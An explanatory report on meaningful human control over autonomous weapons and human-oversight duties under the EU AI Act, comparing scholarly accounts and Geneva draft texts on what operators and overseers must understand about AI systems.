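# Meaningful Human Control and Legal Human-Oversight Duties as Requirements to Understand AI Systems

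## Two sets of rules and five kinds of understanding

In the debate on weapons, meaningful human control is the demand that human control over the use of force be real and not nominal. Its closest civilian counterpart is human oversight, a duty under the European Union's AI Act to assign certain AI systems a person who can monitor them and, where needed, overrule or stop them. Authority to approve or stop a system is not enough to meet either demand, because a person who does not know what the system can do, or what its output means, would be doing little better than guessing. Both the AI Act and the proposals on weapons therefore include a *comprehension requirement*, the part of the duty that concerns what the person must understand.

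### Autonomous weapons and the talks in Geneva

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. The definition depends on function rather than appearance, so it excludes a remotely piloted drone whose operator chooses each target. According to an explainer by the Turkish news channel Anews, an autonomous weapon can attack based on sensor data and predefined target characteristics, so its operator may not know exactly which target it will hit, when or where. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI, although AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict and explain.

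States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons which cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its rules on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, are in separate protocols, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could become another. A Group of Governmental Experts does the preparatory work. States in the Group decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In 2023 states gave the Group a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (reprinted in United Nations, 2025). This meant drafting the parts of an agreement without settling whether it would be binding. The Group's chair reports in a United Nations transcript that the Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*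 (2026), an AFP dispatch in The Express Tribune, reports that 128 countries backed the text.

Most states then got less than they had asked for. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October, and that a Peruvian ambassador had proposed treaty negotiations with a draft protocol due by 2028. The Convention's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of the 21st. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the new mandate, and the conference settled on "develop". The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.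 The International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), called this a missed opportunity, while the UN's disarmament chief emphasized that a binding treaty is still possible.

As of December 2026, there is no treaty on autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law, the general law of armed conflict, still applies to them as to any other weapon. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Without a treaty, any international requirement to understand autonomous weapons is, for now, either an inference from that general law or a proposal for a future text.

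### High-risk systems, providers, deployers and overseers

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its strictest duties short of a ban apply to *high-risk AI systems*. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first is by being a product, or a safety component of a product, that must pass a third-party conformity assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act. National Law Review gives medical devices as an example. The second is by having a use listed as sensitive in Annex III, which includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

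Annex III (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", which sort patients by urgency. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, applies this to systems that prioritise patients in an emergency department without assessing or diagnosing them. A tool that also diagnosed patients might instead be covered through medical device law, which matters for the timetable below.

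This report refers to three roles. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. Both definitions come from the European Commission's *Article 3*, its online copy of the Act's definitions, and either role can be filled by a company, a public body or an individual. In the Commission's example, a firm that develops a tool for screening CVs is the provider and a bank that uses it is the deployer. The *overseer* is the natural person (a human being, not a company) assigned to monitor the system and, where needed, disregard, override or stop it. "Overseer" is this report's shorthand for the wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provision on human oversight, which is "natural persons to whom human oversight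 is assigned". In the triage example, a software company is the provider, the hospital is the deployer and a nurse may be the overseer.

Providers and deployers are usually organisations, but one person has to have the understanding. This kind of comprehension requirement can go unmet through no fault of that person, because someone else had to supply the understanding.

### Where one set of rules stops

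Article 2(3) of the AI Act, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems in so far as they are marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a public or a private body. According to the preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, the legislators excluded defence because it is subject to public international law, which they considered the more appropriate framework. There is still no international treaty dedicated to autonomous weapons.

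The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and to a border agency, the Act covers the sale to the border agency but not the army's use. The boundary is less clear for security services. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. Article 14 does not apply to purely military systems, so fielding a weapon that its operator does not understand cannot breach it. Nor do the Geneva texts govern a hospital's use of AI. The two sets of rules share an idea but apply to different uses, so an argument about one can inform a question about the other but cannot settle it.

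### When the AI Act's duties begin

The Act's duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include the nurse's triage system, and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through the product laws in Annex I. The European Parliament and the Council said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were both late. Guides that predate the summer of 2026 still give the old date.

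The human oversight provision is among the postponed duties, so no provider has to meet it in December 2026. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. If a provider has lawfully sold even one copy of a type and model by then, it can keep selling the unchanged design without meeting the new requirements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private hospital could therefore use a triage system for years without its provider ever having been required to design it for human oversight.

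One duty that concerns understanding has applied since February 2025. Article 4 of the Act deals with AI literacy, the general knowledge that staff need to work with AI. It too became softer in July 2026. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate. They must now take measures to support the development of literacy, but under the new text they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. A deployer can therefore fulfil the duty by making an effort at training, even if a particular overseer does not understand a particular system.

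### Five kinds of understanding

People mean different things by "understanding a system", and this causes much of the disagreement over human control. The division into five kinds below is a reading aid with no legal standing, and a single legal phrase can cover more than one kind.

Two invented cases help distinguish them. In the first, an officer at a headquarters uses software that has searched hours of drone footage and flagged a vehicle as a possible missile launcher, with a score of 0.9. Nothing happens unless the officer approves. In the second, a nurse in a crowded emergency department uses a system that ranks waiting patients by urgency. Doctors see the patients in that order unless the nurse changes it.

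| Kind | What it is | The officer | The nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of limits | Knowing what a system can and cannot do, and in which conditions it fails | Knows that the software mistakes lorries carrying pipes for launchers, and does worse in haze | Knows that the system is unreliable for small children |
| Anticipation of effects | Being able to foresee, within bounds, what a system will bring about in a given setting | Can foresee roughly how many vehicles it will propose over this town tonight, and who is likely to be near them | Can foresee that on a busy night patients with vague symptoms will wait for hours |
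| Reading an output | Knowing what a particular output means and how much weight it bears | Knows what the 0.9 measures | Knows whether a middle rank means "can wait" or "too little data to tell" |
| Checking an output | Being able to tell, independently of the system, whether a particular output is right | Studies the footage, or asks an observer on the ground | Examines the patient |
| Knowledge of workings | Knowing how a system produces its outputs internally | Knows how the network turns pixels into a score | Knows how the model combines pulse, age and complaint |

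People can have any one of these without the others. An experienced nurse can check a model's ranking of patients very well without knowing how the model works, and an engineer who built the model may be unable to tell whether a patient is having a heart attack. A system's limits are the same wherever it is used, but anticipating its effects requires knowledge of the place. The same targeting software, with the same weaknesses, will have very different effects over an empty desert and over a market town.

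Knowledge of limits and the reading of an output are the easiest pair to confuse, as an example with made-up figures shows. Suppose the officer has learned from test reports that the software flags 90 per cent of real launchers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of other vehicles. If 20 of the 1,000 vehicles in the area are launchers, the software will flag 18 of them, along with 98 of the other 980 vehicles. Only 18 of the 116 flagged vehicles are launchers, fewer than one in six. An officer who takes a flag to be "90 per cent certain" knows the software's limits but misreads its output, because the chance that a flagged vehicle is a launcher also depends on how rare launchers are in the area.

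The officer and the nurse also have different roles in the decision process. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human whose contribution the process needs before it can produce any decision from one who can only correct a process that runs by itself. They compare the first, here the officer, to a gate and the second, here the nurse, to a switch. An officer who understands too little lets bad proposals through by approving them, while a nurse who understands too little lets bad rankings take effect by doing nothing. The nurse therefore has the additional task of noticing which of forty rankings deserves a second look. Baum and Laux add that, for oversight to be effective, a person in the right position also needs the capacities, information and authority to use it.

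By the definition given earlier, the officer's software is not an autonomous weapon, since a human approves each target. Without the approval step, it would become part of one. The officer would then activate the weapon without seeing individual proposals before the strike, and so would have nothing to read or check. Any understanding would have to be in place before activation and consist of knowledge of the weapon's limits and anticipation of its effects, perhaps with some knowledge of its workings. A rule requiring a human to check each target would in effect prohibit autonomous weapons, but some would be allowed if the rule required foreseeable effects instead.

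Examining the patient is a useful check as long as the nurse's judgement is at least as good as the system's, or draws on information the system lacks. But systems are improving, and on some tasks they already outperform the people who oversee them. This raises the questions of which of the five kinds of understanding the rules require, and which of them a person can still have of a system that outperforms that person.

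## How understanding became a condition of meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision that obliges states to review new weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on the United Kingdom's policy towards autonomous weapons. The group deliberately left "meaningful" undefined. Its *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) described the word as a sign that the necessary form of control still needed defining. Campaigners, military analysts, lawyers and philosophers have since offered definitions. Those discussed below all require some human understanding, but they differ over who must understand and how much.

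### From having information to being aware

The 2013 paper had three elements, which the US military academy's Modern War Institute reproduces in *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*. "Action" meant that a person must take a positive step to start an attack, and "accountability" meant that the people behind the attack must answer for its outcome. Only "information" concerned understanding. It covered the target area, the reason for proposing any particular object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there. It did not cover the weapon's own weaknesses. "Information" therefore includes two of the five kinds of understanding, anticipating effects and reading an output. The officer using the targeting software, for example, would need to know why it had proposed this vehicle.

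An officer may also have all the information on the screen and understand none of it. The political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 addressed this problem in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for the Geneva talks. They argued that a person who simply presses a fire button when a computer gives the signal, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. That person has full authority, since nothing fires until they press the button, but lacks understanding. Roff and Moyes therefore in effect made understanding part of control.

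Roff and Moyes then named four elements of control. Two of them, timely human action and accountability, are mainly about power and blame. The third, accurate information, means that users should understand the outcome they seek, the technology, and the context in which it will work. The fourth is predictable, reliable and transparent technology, which Roff and Moyes valued partly because these properties help a user understand the machine. Transparency meant that an operator could query the system about its goals and the reasoning behind an action, through an interface suited to practical users rather than an ideal user in a laboratory.

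Together, these elements require people to know a system's limits, anticipate its effects and interpret its output. It is less clear whether they also require people to know how the system works internally. Article 36 defined transparent technology as technology whose practical users "can understand how it works", which suggests that they do. But its examples are about behaviour. A commander should know what kinds of object the weapon will treat as targets, and whether it will hit them with a large blast or a narrow one. Someone could learn both facts from test reports without knowing what happens inside the software.

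Both papers also specified the level at which this understanding is needed. The law of armed conflict places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes inferred that a human must make a legal judgement about each attack, at the tactical level. A general's approval of a whole campaign would not be enough, because a commander knows less about who will be present as the area grows and the time lengthens. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) gave the example of Israel's Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars to destroy. In that time civilians may arrive, or the enemy may move a radar next to a school. A commander who understands the weapon's limits equally well throughout the flight is therefore less able to anticipate its effects in the ninth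 hour than in the first.

This argument depends on what counts as one attack, which Roff and Moyes conceded the law does not define in practical terms. An attack can involve several strikes on several objects. A state could therefore describe a week of autonomous strikes across a province as a single attack and make only one judgement about it. Roff and Moyes wanted to require meaningful human control partly to prevent this.

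A year later, Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) proposed questions for the officials who review new weapons before deployment. One was whether they sufficiently understood the weapon's "target profiles", the sensor data that stand in for a target. If a weapon is designed to detect the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle, reviewers should find out what else gives off a similar pattern. They should also ask whether a commander will be able to understand the place and period of use well enough. The paper allowed for a trade-off in which a weapon with broad profiles might need to operate in a smaller area and for a shorter time.

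### How much an operator needs to know

The main challenge to the campaigners' early standards came from Horowitz and Scharre (2015), two analysts at the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, they objected to definitions that armies have never met. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another campaigning body, had demanded in 2014 that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area". Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have fought without such awareness since at least the catapult. They counted a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range as having meaningful control, even though the pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers.

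They contrasted the pilot with a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Both respond to a signal from a machine, but the pilot combines it with knowledge of the weapon, the potential targets and the overall situation, and judges whether to fire.

Horowitz and Scharre drew three components of meaningful human control from cases like these. The first is that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. The second is that they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. The third is that proper design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon. The first two concern understanding directly, and the third does so through training, which should teach operators how the weapon behaves in particular environments and where its limitations lie. Operators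 therefore need to know the weapon's limits, anticipate its effects and read an output. The pilot has no independent way to check the radar's output and need not know how its software works.

Tying the amount of information to lawfulness makes the standard flexible. An operator needs to know far more about bystanders when firing into a town than when firing at a warship far from any other vessel. The drawback is that Horowitz and Scharre derived their standard from weapons already in use, and some of those have failed badly. They cited the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed the pilots. Roff and Moyes left open how far current practice should shape expectations, given that control over existing weapons is already limited. If a definition has to fit every weapon that armies now accept, it cannot be used to show that one of those weapons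 is not under meaningful human control.

### Levels of control and the operator's three roles

Part of the dispute came from treating all weapons alike. The roboticist Noel Sharkey instead ranked the ways a human and a program can share choosing and attacking targets. The table uses Amoroso and Tamburrini's slightly modified version of his ranking. The ranking describes who acts, and the right-hand column adds the understanding that each arrangement requires.

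| Level | Division of work | What the human needs to understand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts any attack | The weapon's limits and its likely effects; there is no proposal to read |
| 2 | A program suggests several targets and a human chooses among them | The same, plus reading the suggestions and checking them well enough to choose |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | The same, with reading and checking concentrated on one proposal |
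| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a human can override or abort | The same, with reading and checking done in whatever time the weapon leaves |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks within goals set beforehand | The weapon's limits and likely effects, all before activation |

The officer works at level 3. Level 4 makes the overseer's job much harder, though it looks like only a slightly weaker form of control. Amoroso and Tamburrini warned that ever faster weapons would reduce supervision to a formality. They also warned that automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite reasons for doubt, gets worse when a person can only override choices the machine has already made.

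They wanted levels 1 and 2 to be the default for all weapons, with exceptions only where states agree on them. One exception would allow level 4 for purely defensive systems that shoot down missiles and shells. Another would allow level 3 for attacks on people or occupied vehicles in settings such as deserts and the high seas, provided no civilians are there. The officer's software, which proposes vehicles as targets in and around a town, would not qualify for either exception.

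Amoroso and Tamburrini based these rules on three roles that a human has to keep, each of which needs a different kind of understanding. As a "fail-safe actor", the human stops a malfunctioning weapon from striking civilians or causing excessive harm. To do this, the human has to check the system's output, and knowing the system's limits helps. Amoroso and Tamburrini cited image-recognition systems that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles in deliberately difficult tests. Almost anyone looking at the pictures would catch these errors. The two argued that because machines and people fail in different ways, a human check can prevent some disasters even if the weapon makes fewer mistakes overall.

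The human serves as an "accountability attractor", someone a court could hold criminally responsible. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so this role depends on anticipating the weapon's effects. Amoroso and Tamburrini borrowed a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not come about without the order. To apply the test, commanders must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one they have in mind. They often cannot be confident of this in a cluttered setting, and if the weapon made a bizarre error, they could plausibly say that they could not have foreseen it.

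The last role, "moral agency enactor", exists to protect human dignity, on the view that a person, not a machine, should decide whether someone lives or dies. It requires less technical understanding than the other two. The officer needs to understand that people are in the vehicle and what approval will do to them, which is a simple form of anticipating effects.

None of the roles requires operators to know how a network computes its scores. But Amoroso and Tamburrini asked that weapons give operators understandable information about the system's data processing and the reasons for each proposed target, and that training cover the system's known and likely limits. Reasons help the officer read an output, and they may help the officer check it if they point to something visible in the footage.

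### Tracking and tracing

These proposals specify what a person should know but don't explain why knowledge should matter to control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended these two conditions from individuals to systems of people and machines, and called the resulting conditions tracking and tracing.

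Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant humans, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. To apply it, one first decides what belongs to the system, which in the officer's case is the software, the officer and the procedure that connects them. One then identifies the reasons, which here are to destroy missile launchers and to spare everyone and everything else. Finally, one varies the facts and asks whether the system's behaviour would change with them.

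Suppose the flagged vehicle is really a lorry carrying pipes. If the officer studies the footage, sees the pipes and refuses approval, the system as a whole has tracked the reasons even though the software made a mistake. If the officer approves because the score is 0.9, the system has not tracked them. The software may be working exactly to its specification in both cases. Because tracking is a property of the whole system, it does not require any particular person to have particular knowledge. In this case, though, it holds only because the officer can check the software's output.

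Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design or use who can appreciate the system's capabilities and possible effects, and their own moral responsibility for what it does. The first of these combines knowledge of limits with anticipation of effects. The second, awareness of one's own responsibility, isn't covered by any of the five kinds. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) quotes Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conclusion that commanders need "a sound understanding of the function, capabilities, and limitations" of the weapons they use. The officer meets the requirement if they know about the pipes and the haze, can foresee roughly what a night's approvals will lead to, and realise that they will have to answer for them.

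A system can meet the tracking condition but fail the tracing condition. Imagine that a contractor replaces the software with a version that can tell launchers from lorries in any weather and never proposes a target with civilians nearby. Its proposals now vary with the facts as the army would wish. However, the officer has had an hour's training and knows only that the new version is "very accurate". The engineers know its test results but not where or how the army uses it. The commander who ordered it thinks the engineers are responsible, and the engineers think the officer is. The strikes are the right ones, but nobody in the chain both understands the system and recognises that they are answerable for it.

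Even if the strikes are the right ones, this arrangement has two problems. The first is that no one can fairly be blamed if something goes wrong. The second is safety, because the system tracks the army's reasons under present conditions, and conditions change. If the enemy starts building decoys that are new to the software, someone has to realise that its good record no longer applies, and no one in this chain is in a position to do so.

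A system can also satisfy tracing but fail tracking. This happens when an officer knows that the software is poor in haze but uses it in haze anyway, without looking at the footage. The officer is easy to hold responsible because they knew about the problem. Understanding therefore does not guarantee good control, and a system that satisfies tracing still needs testing.

### Prediction and explanation

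Tracing does not specify whether appreciating a system's capabilities means being able to predict what it does or being able to explain why. Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, treats predictability and understandability in military AI as separate properties. Anyone can understand how a landmine works, for example, but not predict who will step on it. Conversely, the officer may have learned from long experience when the software is right without knowing why.

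Predicting a system's behaviour without being able to explain it becomes risky when conditions change. Kwik retells a well-known story about a neural network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones, apparently with high accuracy, but had actually learned to tell overcast skies from sunny ones. The story may not be true, but it illustrates how test results can mislead. A user who knew what the network was responding to would have expected it to fail when the weather changed, while one who knew only its accuracy would not. Understanding how the network works is valuable here because it helps the user know its limits. Good tests in varied weather would have exposed the same fault without anyone looking inside the network.

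Kwik, a legal scholar in Amsterdam, tried to combine the competing accounts into one framework. He collected statements from governments, organisations and scholars between 2013 and 2021, and sorted what they considered necessary for meaningful human control into five facets: awareness, weaponeering, context control, prediction and accountability. Weaponeering is the decision whether to use a particular weapon. Context control means restricting the weapon's targets, area or time, or in some accounts keeping a live link so that a person can intervene. He arranged the facets in the order that the person who decides to deploy the weapon must address them. Awareness comes first because the others depend on it.

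Awareness has several parts. Technical awareness is knowledge of the system's capabilities and limitations. Contextual awareness is knowledge of the surroundings. Interaction awareness is knowing how the system will react to those surroundings, including enemy attempts to interfere with it. Kwik compares this to an artillery officer's ability to allow for the wind. Together, these three allow a person to anticipate the weapon's effects, and they correspond to the facet of prediction. Kwik adds assessment awareness, which means finding out after an attack what happened and using that knowledge in the next decision. Reading and checking an output matter mainly if a human stays linked to the weapon after launch. Some of Kwik's sources consider such real-time participation essential, while others deny that the law requires it.

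Kwik also reports a disagreement about what to do when understanding is poor. One view in his material is that commanders who do not fully understand an advanced system can compensate by confining it to a small area and a short time. But in earlier work with Tom van Engers, Kwik argued that a system too opaque for its deployer to understand sufficiently cannot lawfully be used at all. The two positions are closer than they look, because a deployer who restricts a system, unlike one who refuses to use it, must understand it well enough to know which restrictions help. Confining the tank detector to a small field would not have helped if the sky clouded over. Tight limits can make up for not knowing how often a system fails, but only if they also limit the harm that any failure could do.

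The framework gives less guidance on how much is required. Kwik gave every statement equal weight and looked for what they had in common, a method that works well for finding shared categories but is poorly suited to finding a threshold. He acknowledges this limit and leaves for later work how much transparency states must design into their systems to make technical awareness possible.

### When no single person understands the whole

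These accounts are easiest to picture with one commander or operator, but Merel Ekelhof, a scholar of military targeting, objected in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that armed forces do not work that way. Many people share the work of targeting, and no single operator has ever understood the whole process. Horowitz and Scharre describe a typical case in which a pilot bombs a fixed target that lawyers, staff and commanders have approved in advance. The pilot did not choose the target and may rely entirely on sensors and computers to find and hit it. If meaningful human control required the pilot to understand everything, ordinary conventional bombing would not meet the requirement.

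The usual reply is that understanding may be distributed. Horowitz and Scharre say that no one in the chain needs the complete picture, as long as people do not trust one another blindly and each is accountable for their own part. A summary of research on military human-machine teams by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute goes further, stating that several people may exercise control at different moments, so that control emerges from their interaction and does not belong to any one of them.

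Whether this satisfies tracing depends on what the members of the chain pass on to one another. In the earlier example of 20 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, if haze raised the share of other vehicles wrongly flagged from 10 to 30 per cent, the software would still flag 18 launchers, but also 294 of the other 980 vehicles. Only 18 of the 312 flags would be right, or about one in seventeen.

An engineer at the manufacturer knows the 30 per cent figure, an intelligence analyst knows that launchers are rare in this area, and a forecaster knows that there will be haze tonight. Together they could work out that almost every flag will be wrong, but none of them can do so alone. If they do not talk to each other, the officer goes on approving vehicles. Tracing fails because nobody is in a position to appreciate the likely effects, even though the organisation as a whole has all the facts.

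An organisation can distribute the work of finding things out, but the conclusion has to reach a person who can act on it. Here, someone has to put the pieces together and tell the officer that tonight about one flag in seventeen will be a launcher. The officer does not need to know in detail where the figure came from or be able to repeat the calculation. Article 36 had already made this point in 2016. It accepted that many people and systems may supply the information, but insisted that understanding of the aim, the technology and the context "must coalesce" somewhere, so that an informed judgement is possible.

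A looser reading of tracing would let a group satisfy the condition together, with each member responsible for one part. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that after an unlawful strike, operators, manufacturers, programmers and reviewers could all defend themselves by pointing to their limited roles, or to the difficulty of testing a weapon against every situation, and a court might find that none of them had the required knowledge. Sharing responsibility this way works only if someone has agreed beforehand to answer for all the parts together.

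Accounts also differ on where in the chain the person who understands the system may be. Tracing allows this person to be on the design side, while Roff and Moyes insist on a human at the tactical level. Designers may be able to foresee the effects of a system that shoots down incoming shells around a fixed base fairly well, since these vary little from one base to the next. They cannot do this for software that picks out vehicles in a town, because the effects depend on who is on the road at the time. The person therefore has to be closer to the attack when the effects depend more on the surroundings.

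Later work treats meaningful human control as a matter of degree. In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass argue that it varies with the setting and with the competence of the people and machines available, and they describe five patterns for dividing the work. On this view, the amount of understanding needed also varies. An arrangement that works with an experienced imagery analyst may fail with a new recruit, even with the same software and instructions.

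The tracing condition has a further gap, which is clear from Baum and Laux's 2026 distinction between the human as a gate and the human as a switch. Someone who is neither can satisfy the condition. An engineer in another country might understand the targeting software perfectly, foresee its effects and accept responsibility for them, but have no means of stopping a strike, so the engineer's understanding would not protect anyone.

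## What states have written about understanding in the weapons talks

The law of armed conflict has rules that a commander cannot follow without some understanding of the weapon, but no separate rule requires that understanding. In Geneva in 2026, states argued over whether to write that condition down and how to word it.

### What existing law takes for granted

The duty of distinction permits attacks only on military targets, and nobody can direct a weapon at a target without some idea of what it will hit. The duty of proportionality requires a forecast, because Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage "anticipated". The duty of precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, including in their choice of weapon, so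 they have to compare the likely effects of their options.

A speaker for Utrecht University argued in Geneva on 2 September 2026 that predictability is not a legal requirement in its own right, but that precaution and proportionality "presume the ability to foresee the effects of attacks". The statement appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of transcripts of the Group's sessions. The UN produces these by speech recognition and does not treat them as official records, so the wording may not be exact.

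Of the five kinds of understanding, the three duties directly involve only anticipating effects. Knowing a weapon's limits matters as a way to anticipate its effects, since a commander who does not know that a weapon fails in haze will misjudge what it will do on a hazy night. None of the duties depends on knowing how the software works inside.

The duties also do not require the forecast to be right. Israel's delegate stressed this on the same day, according to the United Nations transcript of the morning session. On Israel's reading, attackers must make reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm from the information reasonably available to them, but the law does not require that a weapon's effects be predictable before it can lawfully be used, because unexpected things often happen in battle.

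A hypothetical case shows where this reading and Utrecht's lead to different results. A commander has two weapons available for a strike near a village. Tests of the first in similar villages suggest that it will harm at most two bystanders. The manufacturer has tested the second only in deserts, and nobody can say what it will do among houses. On Utrecht's reading, the law presupposes foreseeable effects, so the commander may not use the second weapon here at all. On Israel's reading, legality depends on whether the commander's assessment was reasonable given what anyone could have known. The lack of a forecast does not by itself rule out the second weapon, though a reasonable commander might well refuse it anyway.

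### What the United States asks of its own forces

In Geneva, the United States resisted a general duty to understand autonomous weapons, though it had already imposed something close to one on its own forces. The January 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 required the armed services to train operators and commanders to understand the functioning, capabilities and limitations of a weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions. Interfaces had to be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testing had to give enough confidence that a weapon would work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts to it. The directive's central standard was that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

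These provisions cover knowing a system's limits, anticipating its effects and reading its output, but they are a department's instructions to its own staff. The department can change them without asking anyone, and no other state has grounds to complain if it ignores them. This helps explain the American position in Geneva, where delegates accepted that soldiers should understand their weapons but objected to an international text that would make understanding an obligation.

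### The draft of December 2025

The fullest draft from before the final year of talks is the *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS). The Group had reached only provisional consensus on it. The text uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" where campaigners say "meaningful human control", and it spreads the comprehension requirement over several clauses.

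| Clause | Form | Who has to understand | Kind of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use if effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires | Prohibition | Nobody named; in practice, whoever decides on the attack | Anticipation of effects |
| A human assesses the legal obligations, in particular with regard to the effects of the weapon's targeting functions | "Should" | A human in the chain of command | Anticipation of effects |
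| Effects "can be adequately anticipated and controlled" | "Should" | Those responsible for the use | Anticipation of effects |
| Capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood" | "Should" | Nobody named; training is for the chain of command and operators | Knowledge of limits; anticipation of effects |
| Understandable human-machine interfaces | "Should" | Nobody named; in practice, users | Reading an output |
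| Training in the capabilities and limitations of the autonomous functions | "Should" | Personnel | Knowledge of limits |

The only clause in the table worded as a prohibition concerns the weapon and the circumstances of its use, and does not mention understanding. A commander's understanding still matters, because without it nobody can tell whether the clause's condition is met. The clauses that mention understanding or training are recommendations. The one asking that capabilities and limitations "are understood" was in a list of things states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, asked the Group to delete the latter phrase because the campaign coalition wanted the text to become a binding treaty.

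No clause calls for checking an output, because an autonomous weapon doesn't give a person a proposal to examine before it acts. The interface clause is also less useful here than it would be for the officer with the targeting software. A commander who has activated an autonomous weapon might use the interface to see where it is, what it is searching for and whether it has fired.

A requirement to know how the weapon works is also missing. The closest provision is that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This doesn't require anyone to understand the weapon, but it protects the understanding people already have. Without it, a commander who learned a weapon's limits in training could be relying on outdated knowledge because the weapon had since changed.

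The draft specifies more carefully how states should produce the understanding than who should have it. States were to test weapons, with "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments", and to give guidance, training and instructions. The Group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed the word "realistic" in August 2026 because delegates disagreed about what counts as a realistic simulation. Ireland, Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted realistic testing kept in the text, and on 3 September Russia itself proposed a wording with "realistic simulations". Utrecht's speaker worried more about the loss of "variable", which had described the testing environments. Without it, a state could test a weapon in a narrow range of conditions and still comply. The tank detector that had learned to recognise cloudy skies instead of tanks would pass such a test if every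 trial took place in the same weather.

### Four words about the machine

The December draft does not contain the words "predictability", "reliability", "traceability" or "explainability". They returned in 2026 as a new item under the clause on understanding, and the July draft of the Group's report contained all four. The clause was paragraph 39 in July, 40 in the Chair's August suggestions and 39 again in September, so it is safer to call it "the understanding clause" than to cite it by number.

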